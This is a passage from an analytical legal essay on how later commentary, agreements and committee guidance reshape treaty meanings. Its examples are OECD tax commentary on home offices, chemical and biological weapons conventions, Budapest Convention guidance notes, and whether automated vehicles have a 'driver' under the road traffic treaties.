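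It was harder to decide when an employee's home office gave the company a permanent establishment. Vazquez (2026), in *Unpacking the Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance under the 2025 Update*, explains that the main question was whether the home was at the company's "disposal", a condition that appears in the commentary but not in Article 5(1). Before 2017 the commentary gave no guidance on home offices, and countries developed different tests for the same words. Germany required the company to have a permanent and uncontested right to the home, Canadian judges looked for unrestricted access, and in Norway it could be enough that the employer provided equipment or a space.

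The 2017 commentary set two conditions. The employee had to use the home continuously for the company's business, and the company had to require this, for example by providing no office for a job that clearly needed one. The commentary did not specify how much use counted as continuous, and its example was hard to apply to work that needs only a laptop. It also predicted that the status of home offices would "rarely be a practical issue". Three years later the pandemic sent millions of people home to work, and the OECD issued temporary guidance in April 2020 and again in January 2021.

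Baker McKenzie's *OECD issues 2025 update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) reports that the latest update deleted the two 2017 paragraphs and replaced their test. Under the new test, as summarised in Mondaq's *Permanent establishment and remote work*, a home abroad is generally not a permanent establishment if the person works there for less than half of their working time. Above that level, the main question is whether the company has a commercial reason for the person to be in that country, such as meeting customers there. When it announced the update, the OECD (2025) said that remote work had grown since the pandemic and that governments and businesses needed more certainty. Ross Martin's *OECD Model Tax Convention updated* notes that the wording of Article 5 is unchanged.

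The OECD calls this a clarification, but it could change the result for some companies. Under the 2017 text, an employee who simply preferred to work at home would probably not have created a permanent establishment. Under the new test, they might create one if their presence is useful for the company's business there. A company that provides no office but has no commercial reason to be in the country is probably better off than before. Vazquez adds that the new guidance no longer focuses on "disposal", so it is uncertain whether disposal remains a central condition for remote work.

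### Static and dynamic reading

On a static reading, a court uses the commentary as it stood when the two states concluded their treaty, while on a dynamic reading it uses the latest version. The OECD favours the dynamic reading, within limits. In the introduction to its 2003 Model, it invited members to interpret their treaties in line with the commentaries "as modified from time to time". It accepted that changes are irrelevant where a treaty's provisions differ in substance from the amended articles, and described many amendments as mere clarifications.

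The OECD applies new commentary to old treaties mainly because the commentary records what its members agree the existing words mean. On that view, applying a new passage does not change the treaty. The practical reasons are that governments could not renegotiate thousands of treaties whenever working habits changed, and that under a static reading identical words would mean different things depending on the year of signature. The WTO's Appellate Body raised this last concern in the Chinese online music case.

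The case for a static reading is largely about consent. A parliament that approved a treaty could read the commentary that existed at the time, but it has no vote on later versions. Tax officials draft those versions, and their governments may collect more tax as a result. States outside the OECD do not take part in approving them.

The Vienna Convention does not settle whether changes to the OECD commentary apply to existing treaties. If both treaty partners are OECD members and both approved the new text, it looks somewhat like a subsequent agreement. But the OECD only recommends that its members follow the commentary, and the two partners may not have agreed to anything about their own treaty.

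### Prévost Car

A Canadian company, Prévost Car, paid dividends to a Dutch holding company, which passed on substantially the same amounts to its shareholders, Volvo in Sweden and Henlys in the United Kingdom. Under Canada's 1986 treaty with the Netherlands, Canada could tax the dividends at only 5 per cent if the Dutch company was their "beneficial owner". If the shareholders were the beneficial owners, the rates were 15 per cent for Volvo and 10 per cent for Henlys.

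Neither the treaty nor the 1977 Model behind it had a settled definition of "beneficial owner". The trial judge relied partly on an OECD report about conduit companies, which only pass money through to others, and on the OECD's 2003 changes to the commentary. The report dates from 27 November 1986, the day the treaty came into force, so the negotiators could not have worked from the final text of either document.

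In *Her Majesty the Queen v. Prévost Car Inc* (2009), the Federal Court of Appeal approved this use of later documents. Justice Décary held that a later commentary can guide interpretation if it fairly interprets the Model's words, does not conflict with the commentary in place when the states made their treaty, and has drawn no objection from either state. He accepted the OECD documents "insofar as they are eliciting, rather than contradicting, views previously expressed".

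The judgment supports a dynamic reading less strongly than it seems to. Counsel for both sides agreed that the judge could use later OECD documents, so nobody argued against doing so. In an older case, the same court had called the 1977 commentary "somewhat suspect" as a guide to a treaty signed in 1942, although one judge thought that such commentaries could help.

The taxpayer also won. The government wanted "beneficial owner" to mean whoever could ultimately benefit from the dividend, and the court rejected that definition partly because it appears nowhere in the OECD documents. The documents therefore helped the taxpayer, and a court might examine a later commentary more closely if it increased somebody's tax.

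### An opera singer and a finance chief

Tax treaties that follow the Model usually also let the two countries' tax authorities resolve doubts about the meaning of a term by agreement, under Article 25(3). In ESTV's *Verständigungsvereinbarung zur Besteuerung von Abfindungszahlungen an Arbeitnehmer* (2010), for example, the German and Swiss authorities agreed that the tax treatment of severance pay depends on its character, such as whether it serves as a kind of pension. Drüen, Kofler and Simonek (2019) explain in *Bindungswirkung von generellen Verständigungsverfahren aus deutscher, österreichischer und schweizerischer Sicht* that such agreements count as treaties and bind the two states under international law.

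Agreements between tax authorities on how to interpret a treaty do not bind German courts. The Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, confirmed this in two judgments of September 2009. Parliament responded with an act in December 2010 that let the finance ministry turn such agreements into ordinances, a form of law that ministries make under powers from parliament. According to Drüen and colleagues, the ministry thought courts could then check little more than whether it had followed the proper procedure and whether there had been a real difficulty to resolve. Twelve days after the act, the ministry issued an ordinance on its agreements with Switzerland.

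The court has refused to apply several of its provisions, including the one on severance pay in 2015. The BFH's *Besteuerungsrecht für Einkünfte eines in der Schweiz auftretenden Chorsängers* (2018) concerned a singer who lived in Germany and performed in Swiss opera choruses. The treaty has a special rule for cross-border commuters, which stops applying if work keeps them from returning home on more than 60 working days a year. The tax authorities had agreed to divide the 60 days when somebody changed employers, but the court found no support for this in the treaty's wording.

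The German judges accepted that an agreement between tax authorities matters for interpretation, but only within the limit set by the treaty's wording, which they called the "Grenzmarke", or boundary mark. They also held that the 2010 act was too vague, because the German constitution requires a law that gives a ministry rule-making power to define the content, purpose and extent of that power.

The singer's case also raised the question of dynamic reading. In 2014 the OECD had added an example to its commentary, specifically mentioning opera singers, in which a performer's pay for rehearsals falls under the same rule as pay for performances. The ministry and the singer disagreed about whether this example could apply to his income from 2012. The court did not need to decide, because his rehearsals prepared for particular performances and so came under the rule anyway, and he lost the case.

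The BFH's *Anwendbarkeit des Art. 15 Abs. 4 DBA-Schweiz 1971/2010 auch ohne Eintragung* (2020) was about a finance chief who lived in Germany and worked for a Swiss company. The treaty lets Switzerland tax the pay of directors and certain other senior staff, and Germany then exempts it. An ordinance limited this rule to people whose position appeared in the commercial register. His entry showed only that he could sign for the company jointly with a colleague, so the German tax office taxed his pay for the 63 of 240 working days he spent in Germany or third countries.

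The judges held that the ordinance added a condition not in the treaty. The treaty has the force of a statute in Germany and ranks above an ordinance, so an ordinance can neither contradict the treaty nor fill its gaps. The ministry cited the International Law Commission's conclusions on subsequent agreements. The court replied that these conclusions apply only within the range of possible interpretations and cannot justify a reading that goes beyond the treaty's wording. The court was stricter than the Commission, which acknowledges that agreed readings sometimes go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

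The BFH's *Grenzgänger nach dem DBA-Schweiz 1971/2010 bei geringfügiger Beschäftigung* (2022) also rejected a minimum number of border crossings for commuters. The authorities have adapted to some extent. The finance ministry (BMF) letter *Konsultationsvereinbarung zu Artikel 15 Absatz 4 DBA-Schweiz* (2023) announced a new agreement with Switzerland on the article about senior staff, which took a judgment of the court into account. A further letter, *Weiterführung der Konsultationsvereinbarung zu Artikel 15 Absatz 4 DBA-Schweiz* (2025), continued the agreement in October 2025.

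Drüen and colleagues think the court was wrong to call the 2010 act vague, because the statute approving each treaty shows what the authorities may agree on. But they reach much the same result, since courts must be able to fully review an ordinance that ranks below the treaty.

In Austria, the general effect of such an agreement depends on whether the government has published it properly in the federal law gazette. In Switzerland, hardly anyone disputes that an agreement within the treaty's limits binds even the highest court. A German-Swiss agreement can therefore bind Swiss judges but not German ones. If the courts then read the treaty differently, both countries may tax the same income, or neither may.

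### India's recorded disagreement

India is not an OECD member, but it has recorded its disagreements with the commentary. Its tax authority wanted Indian buyers and distributors of foreign software to deduct tax from their payments, arguing that the payments were royalties. In *Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence Private Limited v. Commissioner of Income Tax* (2021), the Supreme Court of India decided a large group of these cases together. It held that the licences and distribution agreements gave buyers no right to use the copyright. The payments were therefore not royalties as the treaties defined them, and nobody had to deduct the tax.

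India's recorded positions made no difference. According to a passage reproduced by Tax Management India, India and its partners never amended the definition of royalties in these treaties to match those positions. Kluwer Tax Blog's *Global experts debate landmark Indian ruling on software taxation* (2021) reports the court's reasoning that a tax treaty is essentially a bargain between two states. If India signs a treaty with the Model's wording, the court gives the OECD's commentary full effect until the two states renegotiate.

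The ruling is now secure. One bench dismissed petitions to review it in April 2024, and another did the same on 11 May 2026 in the Supreme Court of India's *Commissioner of Income Tax v. Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence*.

The Indian court's decision is slightly at odds with *Prévost Car*, under which a later commentary counts only if neither state has objected to it. India had objected, and its court followed the commentary anyway. The two approaches are compatible if an objection can block a new reading of a treaty, but not one that the shared text already supports. If a government could block a reading the text already supports, it could amend its treaties alone.

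### Clarifying a term or enlarging a tax

The three courts use different tests, but each asks whether the treaty as concluded can already support the proposed reading. If it can, a later document may help to explain it, but the states need to amend the treaty if the document adds a condition or a category of taxable income. This distinction matters particularly in tax because taxpayers are not parties to the treaty and had no say in the later document. German judges also worry about parliament's role, a concern similar to the American court's in the methyl bromide case.

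This does not mean that taxpayers always win. The BFH's *Besteuerung von Abfindungen nach dem DBA-Luxemburg 2012* (2025) held that Germany could tax severance pay that a resident had received for losing a job in Luxembourg. A German court that follows the wording strictly would presumably also reject an agreement that lowered someone's tax without support in the text.

The home-office test shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. The commentary did not mention home offices in 1990, so for a treaty signed that year, the 2025 test does not contradict any earlier guidance. A court that follows *Prévost Car* could accept the test as a reading of "fixed place of business". Negotiators of a treaty signed in 2019 had the 2017 commentary, under which a home office counted only if the company required the employee to work there. A company whose employee merely chose to work at home could argue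 that the new test contradicts the old one. The newest commentary may therefore apply more easily to an old treaty than to a recent one.

The 50 per cent figure raises a separate difficulty because nothing in Article 5 suggests a number. A German court could object to the figure as one did to the entry in the commercial register. But the commentary, unlike the ordinance, is not presented as legally binding, so a judge can use the figure as a rule of thumb and depart from it when the facts warrant.

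## Chemical and biological weapons: updated lists and a contested vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both a general definition and a set of lists, whereas a tax treaty relies on one phrase, such as "fixed place of business", to cover servers, home offices and later developments. The convention took effect in 1997, and its 193 member states make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In 2019 they added new nerve agents to the lists through a procedure in the treaty. In 2021 they tried to settle the meaning of an exception in the general definition, and had to vote because Russia, China and others disagreed.

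### A ban without a list, and a list for inspectors

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the convention permits, in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if it can kill, permanently harm or temporarily disable people or animals by interfering with how their bodies work. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The ban immediately covers any new poison invented for use in war.

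The convention uses three schedules, rather than this definition, to determine which laboratories and factories inspectors visit. The schedules are lists of particular chemicals in its Annex on Chemicals. Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and carries the strictest duties to declare production and accept inspections. A new agent appears there only after the members add it.

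The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, were missing from the schedules for more than twenty years. On 4 March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was unscheduled. The attack still counted as a use of a chemical weapon, but a laboratory making Novichok did not have the same duties as one making sarin.

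### How the schedules change

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out one procedure for amending the treaty and a simpler one for changing its annexes. An amendment needs a majority of all members to vote for it and none against, and every member that voted for it must then ratify it, so a single government can block the change.

Only changes of "an administrative or technical nature" can use the simpler procedure. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. If one does, the full Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. An approved change takes effect for every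 member 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

This resembles tacit acceptance, but an objection has a different effect. Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a new rule is not bound by it. Here an objection only sends the proposal to the Conference, whose decision binds the objector too, as adjustments do under the ozone treaty.

### Adding the Novichok agents

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok-type agents on 16 October 2018. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Executive Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, but one member objected. The decision does not name the objector. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia at first opposed the proposal but changed its position after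 members accepted a Russian proposal.

Russia had submitted that proposal on 29 November 2018, and a member also objected during that procedure. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes consultations among the four governments and a modified Russian text in September 2019 that added the carbamates, another group of nerve agents. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals, by consensus according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. Chemistry World reports that these were the first chemicals the members had added since 1997.

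The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal. Without the objection, the Novichok families would probably have been on the list by October 2019, about eight months earlier. That was a modest delay in exchange for a text that Russia accepted. The fallback to a vote may have helped, because a lone objector could delay the change but not block it.

The new entries also cover more than known poisons. The Novichok entries define families of chemicals by structure and allow carbon chains of up to ten atoms at several points, so a chemist cannot evade them by slightly lengthening a chain. Some of the chemicals they cover may never have been made.

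CBW Events, a reporting service on these two treaties, explains that members did not have to ratify the changes or even notify the treaty's depositary. They still had work to do at home. In January 2020 the OPCW's staff issued guidance on the declarations and inspections that would follow. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, eight months after the date Article XV set for all members. Canada had co-sponsored one of the proposals, but it probably needed the time to adjust its own rules.

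### What police may use

The general definition needs no update when a new chemical appears, but members can still disagree about which purposes it permits. One permitted purpose in Article II is "[l]aw enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas, which the convention treats as a riot control agent because its effects are irritating and short-lived. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government could argue that its police may use stronger chemicals. The treaty does not specify which chemicals.

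In October 2002 Chechen militants took the audience of a Moscow theatre hostage, and Russian forces pumped an aerosolised drug into the building before storming it. According to a US State Department statement quoted by the Lokmat Times, 129 hostages died. The department also said that some countries might be hiding weapons research behind the law-enforcement exception.

The schedules could not easily solve this problem because the dispute was about one way of using the drugs. The drugs act on the central nervous system, and some, such as fentanyl, are ordinary medicines.

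In a 2018 report, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police need them to work fast. The Board also concluded that the chemicals do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

The members built on this in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). The decision starts from the condition that types and quantities must fit the permitted purpose, then declares that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". This is a reasonable reading of the treaty's words, since a rescue likely to kill many of the people it is meant to save is hard to describe as law enforcement.

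The decision is also narrow, since it does not limit police to riot control agents or cover other permitted uses of these drugs, such as medicine. The members noted that their understanding rests on the current state of science, and asked the board to keep reviewing it. A safe aerosol would weaken the reasoning behind the decision.

### Eighty-five to ten

The proposal had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021). The Conference of the States Parties voted on it on 1 December 2021, with 85 in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2021). Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, Laos, Nicaragua, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against.

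Russia had circulated a paper on the draft, and Iran read out a joint statement on behalf of itself, China, Russia and Syria. Syria could not vote because the members had suspended its voting rights that April.

The main legal objection to the decision is that it changed the treaty without following the amendment procedure. It would have failed as an amendment, because the 85 votes in favor were 12 short of a majority of all members and any one of the ten votes against would have defeated it. Supporters can answer that the decision changes no text and only applies a condition that was always in Article II. That argument is strong for the Moscow case, where the harm was plain, but weaker as support for a rule covering every future aerosol, because Article II makes the lawfulness of a chemical depend on its type and quantity and does not mention how it is delivered.

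The voting pattern suggests that not all the opposition was about law enforcement. Seven of the ten opponents, including Russia and China, also voted against the organisation's annual report and budget at the same session. Ten countries abstained in all three votes. One was Palestine, which explained that it was abstaining "as a matter of principle" and did not object to efforts to prohibit this use (State of Palestine, 2021). France voted in favour and, in its explanation, encouraged further work on the subject.

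After the whaling judgment, the decision can hardly count as a subsequent agreement, whatever the opponents' motives. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1996 of a World Health Organization resolution on the legality of nuclear weapons. According to the International Law Commission, the Court held that this resolution, which members had adopted "not without opposition", could not on its own show that they agreed on what the organization's constitution meant.

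The OPCW decision still carries some weight as supplementary practice of the states that backed it. The Commission also accepts that an international organisation's own practice can help to interpret its founding treaty, and the Conference is an organ of the OPCW. The convention lets the Conference decide any matter related to the convention, but has no clause like NAFTA's that makes an interpretation binding.

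In practice the decision mainly constrains states that were already unlikely to use such a gas. A government that voted in favour would find it very hard to defend using it on a crowd or a hostage-taker, but Russia can reply that it never agreed. The United States said the vote recorded the members' "shared understanding", but the states that did not share it included Russia, whose conduct had prompted the decision. No court has ruled on the point.

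### Understandings by consensus

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose. Article I bans biological agents and toxins when their type or quantity has "no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful uses. But the BWC has no schedules, no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Its parties meet about every five years to review how it is working, and the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) came from one of these meetings.

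At these conferences the parties record "additional understandings", which interpret a provision or give guidance on carrying it out. In 1991 they recorded that Article I covers agents "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans". The article does not specify whom or what a weapon must harm, so the understanding rules out a narrow reading that a government might have used to defend using a crop disease as a weapon. Because the parties adopt these texts by consensus, the International Law Commission cites the 1991 understanding as an example of how a conference text can embody a subsequent agreement.

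The wording of the 1991 understanding still matters. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, counts agriculture, military equipment and AI-enabled risks among the threats that the parties now need to cover. The 1991 understanding does not mention equipment. Article I is broad enough to include a microbe that eats fuel or rubber, but a state could point out that the parties listed only plants, animals and humans. A clarification can create new doubt if readers take its examples as a complete list.

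The process depends on what the parties are willing to leave out. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, describe how delegates in 1980 set aside a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union until they had agreed on a final text. In 1996 they omitted Iraq's admission that it had broken the convention. This did not always work. Talks on a protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, and the parties suspended that year's review conference for almost a year. When they resumed, they could not agree on an article-by-article review, where they record their understandings. The next three conferences each produced one.

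Science has also influenced the understandings less than it was meant to. Article XII requires each review to take account of new scientific developments, but Revill and colleagues find that the parties have never done this in depth. The BWC's parties had no equivalent of the standing scientific board that the OPCW's members could rely on in 2021.

The 2022 conference failed at the same point as the one in 2002. Earlier in 2022, Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of breaching the convention at laboratories in Ukraine and had taken the complaint to the UN Security Council, which did not adopt Russia's resolution. On the last day of the conference, its president asked whether everyone accepted the article-by-article text. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes many minutes of silence before Russia indicated that it could not. The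 president dropped all of that text and the parties agreed on the rest, which CBW Events calls "consensus by deletion".

The failure left the earlier understandings in place, but the parties lost their chance to add to them. They could not easily have voted instead, because their rules allow a vote on substance only after they have exhausted every effort at consensus. A majority text would also have had the same weakness as the OPCW's.

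Instead they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, gave it until the end of 2026 to meet, and encouraged it to finish a year earlier. It had a draft final report by October 2025. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group too must adopt its conclusions by consensus, and the parties will then consider them at the Tenth Review Conference or at a special conference before it. One delegation can therefore stop the process at either stage.

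## "Computer system" and "driver": two treaties that met new computing technology

In 2022 one delegation blocked the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention from adding to their agreed understandings. The parties to the main treaty on computer crime have agreed much more easily that its term "computer system" covers smartphones, tablets and similar devices, without changing the text. The question was harder for two older road traffic treaties, which require every vehicle to have a "driver". Governments disagreed about whether a self-driving car has one.

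### Any device that runs a program

The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, drew up the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. States began signing it in Budapest in 2001. According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, it entered into force on 1 July 2004. The convention requires its parties to punish acts such as breaking into computer systems and damaging data, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States did so in 2006.

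Most of the offences depend on the term "computer system". Article 1 defines it as any device, or group of connected devices, that "pursuant to a program, performs automatic processing of data". The official explanatory report mentions hardware of its time, including processors, printers, video screens and CD readers. But the definition names no kind of machine, so on a plain reading it covers a phone that runs programs.

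The parties still discussed phones at the first meeting of their Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) in March 2006, twenty months after the treaty took effect, and agreed that the definition covered them. The committee did not put this in a formal Guidance Note until December 2012. In the note, which is in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), the committee reasoned that a phone that goes online or sends email is processing "computer data" and creating "traffic data", two other terms the treaty defines, and is therefore acting as a computer system. It concluded that the definition covers mobile phones, smartphones, personal digital assistants, tablets "or similar", which leaves room for devices not yet built.

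This was an easy case, but courts have had trouble with similar ones. In 2011 a Dutch appeal court acquitted a man of hacking a Wi-Fi router because it ruled that a router did not meet the Dutch criminal code's definition of a computer. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2013. Both courts were interpreting a Dutch statute, not the treaty, but the case shows why prosecutors might want the answer in writing beforehand.

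### What a guidance note is worth

The T-CY mostly gave itself the power to interpret the treaty. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Workplan* (2025) gives Article 46 as the committee's legal basis. Under that article, the parties consult periodically to make the treaty work, exchange information and consider amendments. The article does not mention interpretation or give anyone the power to bind the parties. The committee's rules of procedure let it adopt opinions and recommendations on interpretation, including Guidance Notes.

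The committee presents its notes as "the common understanding of the Parties". That wording fits the International Law Commission's test for a subsequent agreement quite well, because every party has a seat on the committee and the note on computer systems sets out what a particular definition includes. Like most subsequent agreements, the notes are not binding.

It is less clear whose understanding the notes record. Only eleven states had joined the convention by the end of 2005, so roughly a dozen took part in the agreement about phones. By September 2025 there were 81 parties. The growth in membership probably matters little for phones, because a state can read the note before it joins. The Council of Europe prints the notes in the same booklet as the treaty, and a government that ratifies without objecting to them appears to accept them. Absences are a bigger problem for new notes. The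 Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records representatives of 67 parties, so at least fourteen were absent, and their silence is weaker evidence of acceptance.

The committee's speed depends on the subject. Its document list on the Council of Europe's website includes an April 2013 draft of a note on identity theft, which the committee adopted that June with four others. A note on orders that make companies hand over subscriber information took longer. The committee had a draft on subscriber information in November 2013, went through several versions of the later note in 2016 and adopted it in writing in February 2017. The slower note affected what police in one country could demand from companies in another, an issue on which the parties' interests diverge.

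Some notes also stretch the treaty's words more than the one about phones did. Article 6 bans making or selling a "device" designed or adapted mainly to commit computer crimes. In its note on botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, the committee decided that a botnet is such a device. This is defensible, since the malicious software adapts the computers, but an ordinary reader would not call thousands of other people's laptops a device.

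A defendant has less reason to complain about this than the taxpayers who objected to new OECD commentary, because the convention obliges states to create offences and the police charge people under national law. A note cannot make an act criminal if the national statute does not. The committee accepts this and warns in several notes that a party whose penalties are too lenient may have to amend its own law.

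Parties that update a treaty through regular meetings also have to keep paying for the meetings. The committee relies on voluntary contributions, and in June 2026 it noted that the project funding its work would run out of money by January 2027.

### Data that might be anywhere

The committee reached the limit of what guidance could do when it took up cross-border searches. The treaty's drafters had discussed at length when police may access data in another country without asking its government, and could agree on only two situations. Under Article 32, police may access publicly available data, and they may access other data "located in another Party" if a person with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. The drafters chose neither to authorise nor to forbid access in other situations.

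Cloud storage made the second situation hard to apply, because police often cannot tell which country the data are in. The committee set up a group on the problem in November 2011 and adopted a Guidance Note in December 2014. In the note's example, police arrest a suspected drug trafficker while his mailbox is open on a tablet. They may read it if he freely consents and they are sure that it is stored in another party's territory.

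If the police are not sure where the data is located, Article 32 does not help them. The committee advised that parties "may need to evaluate themselves the legitimacy" of such a search under their own law and international law. It also said that companies that store data can rarely consent on behalf of their users, and that a user who has accepted a website's general terms may not have given explicit consent. These are sensible readings of "consent" and "located", but they do not resolve the most common difficulty, which is that the police do not know where the data is.

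The committee could hardly have gone further. The definition of a computer system was already open, and counting phones as computer systems took nothing from any party. A wider reading of Article 32, by contrast, would have let foreign police act on other states' territory, and the committee noted that many parties object if foreign police directly approach someone in their country. Some treat it as a crime. A government that never agreed to such searches would have had good grounds to call the new reading a modification of the treaty.

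The parties seem to have seen this early, because the committee had a paper on the elements of a protocol by April 2013, before the note existed. A protocol is an additional treaty that states must ratify separately. After another group studied evidence in the cloud, the committee approved a mandate for negotiations in June 2017, and the protocol opened for signature on 12 May 2022. It lets authorities in one party directly ask companies in another for certain customer information and speeds up co-operation in emergencies, but it does not widen Article 32.

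The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. According to the Council of Europe, it had 52 signatories and four ratifications by spring 2026, the latest from Costa Rica on 15 April. Police still could not use the new rules more than fourteen years after the committee set up its first group on the subject.

### Guidance on AI

The Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025) lists fourteen notes as of November 2025, none of them about AI. In December 2024 the committee decided to set up a working group to study how the convention applies to crimes against AI systems and crimes committed with them. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) mention new guidance notes as one possible result. The group uses the definition of "AI system" in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In June 2026 the committee extended the group's mandate to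 the end of October and asked for the final study at its October meeting.

The committee has already interpreted how Article 9 of the convention applies to AI-generated or altered images. The article covers sexual abuse material involving children, including "realistic images" of a child who may not exist. On 2 June 2026 the T-CY and the committee of a second treaty, on protecting children from sexual abuse, noted in the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026) that the relevant articles of both treaties are technology-neutral, and so apply both to altered pictures of real children and to entirely synthetic ones.

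The reading is sound because the words already included simulated images, however they were made. But Article 9 lets a state opt out of the part on realistic images by entering a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept a provision. The committees could only encourage states to review their reservations, on the grounds that the images had become much more realistic and numerous since the treaties were new. An agreed reading determines what a provision means, but it cannot bind a state that has lawfully excluded it.

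The machine on which an AI model runs is plainly a computer system, so breaking into it is already an offence. The convention may be harder to apply to AI agents that act with little supervision, because its offences require intent and its drafters had human offenders in mind. Governments have been arguing for more than a decade about a similar assumption in the road traffic treaties.

### Can software be a driver?

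The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 let people drive abroad under roughly uniform rules. Some states belong to both and others to only one, such as the United States and Japan, which are parties only to the 1949 convention. Article 8 of each convention requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times.

Lawyers who think an automated system can satisfy these rules argue that a driver steers, brakes and watches the road, so whatever does these things is driving. Qanoon's *Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) gives the 1968 convention's aims as making international traffic easier and roads safer, and a competent automated system would serve both. "Driver" also looks like a generic word in a long-lasting treaty, and courts allow the meaning of such words to evolve.

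The definitions offer some support too, because they include people who guide cattle and other animals along a road. A herdsman does not control each step of each cow, so the drafters must have accepted a loose kind of control over something that moves by itself. The conventions also do not require the driver to sit in the vehicle. On this view, a person who supervises a car remotely could be its driver. The company that operates the car could perhaps be its driver too, since "person" in law often includes companies.

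The argument against counting software as a driver is mostly textual. Both conventions define a driver as a "person", and the rest of the 1968 text is written with a human in mind. Article 8 requires every driver to have the necessary "physical and mental ability" and to be in a fit condition to drive, and drivers in international traffic carry permits. Software cannot be tired or hold a licence. An evolving term can cover new members of its class, as "comercio" came to cover tourism, but a machine is not a new kind of person. The herdsman only weakly supports the other side, because he is a human who is present and can intervene.

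In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that, for certain vehicle standards, it would treat the software of Google's self-driving car as the driver, since no occupant could drive it. But it said it could not use interpretation to get around a standard that required a foot-operated brake, and would have to change that rule. The regulator was applying American rules, but the same distinction is useful for the treaty. "Driver" can perhaps mean whatever drives the vehicle, including software, but a rule about feet or mental fitness needs new wording.

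The textual argument is stronger for a car with nobody in charge of it, because the definition itself uses the word "person". Where a human supervises the car, from inside or remotely, it is reasonable to treat them as the driver, and the dispute is about how much control is enough.

### Two amendments and a resolution

The parties to the 1968 convention first addressed the rules on control. In March 2014 the United Nations working party on road safety, now the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, adopted an amendment on systems that "influence the way vehicles are driven". Such systems comply with the rules on control if they meet international vehicle standards, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment, which took effect in March 2016, removed doubts about features such as automatic braking and lane keeping, but it still assumed that every vehicle had a driver.

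In September 2018 the Global Forum adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles to guide the parties to both conventions. It recommended, among other things, that automated systems obey traffic rules and operate only in the conditions they were designed for. The resolution is not binding, and its recommendations concern how vehicles and their users should behave. It contains no agreed reading of "driver" comparable to the T-CY's statement on phones. Governments that belong to neither convention can take part in the Forum, so it is not a conference of the parties, and even a clear reading would have left open whether the parties themselves had agreed to it.

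The parties to the 1968 convention then changed the text again. The *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020), from UNECE, the UN regional commission that hosts the Forum, contains the amendments that the Forum adopted that September. The amendments define an automated driving system as one that uses hardware and software to control a vehicle on a sustained basis. Under a new Article 34 bis, the requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses such a system, if the system complies with the technical rules and with domestic law on its operation.

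The word "deemed" let both sides accept the article. The parties agreed that a car using approved software needs no other driver, without deciding whether the software itself is a driver. Governments that already believed software could be a driver did not have to give up that view, and those that disagreed got the legal basis they wanted.

The 1968 convention is easy to amend because it uses tacit acceptance. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's records, sent the proposal to the parties on 14 January 2021. The Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad (2021), explains that the change would fail only if more than a third of the parties rejected it or asked for a conference within a year, and that it would not bind parties that did either. It entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. The UN's *Acceptance of Amendments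 to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) reports that the parties accepted a further set of changes, since none had rejected them within the twelve months.

### Why some governments amended and others interpreted

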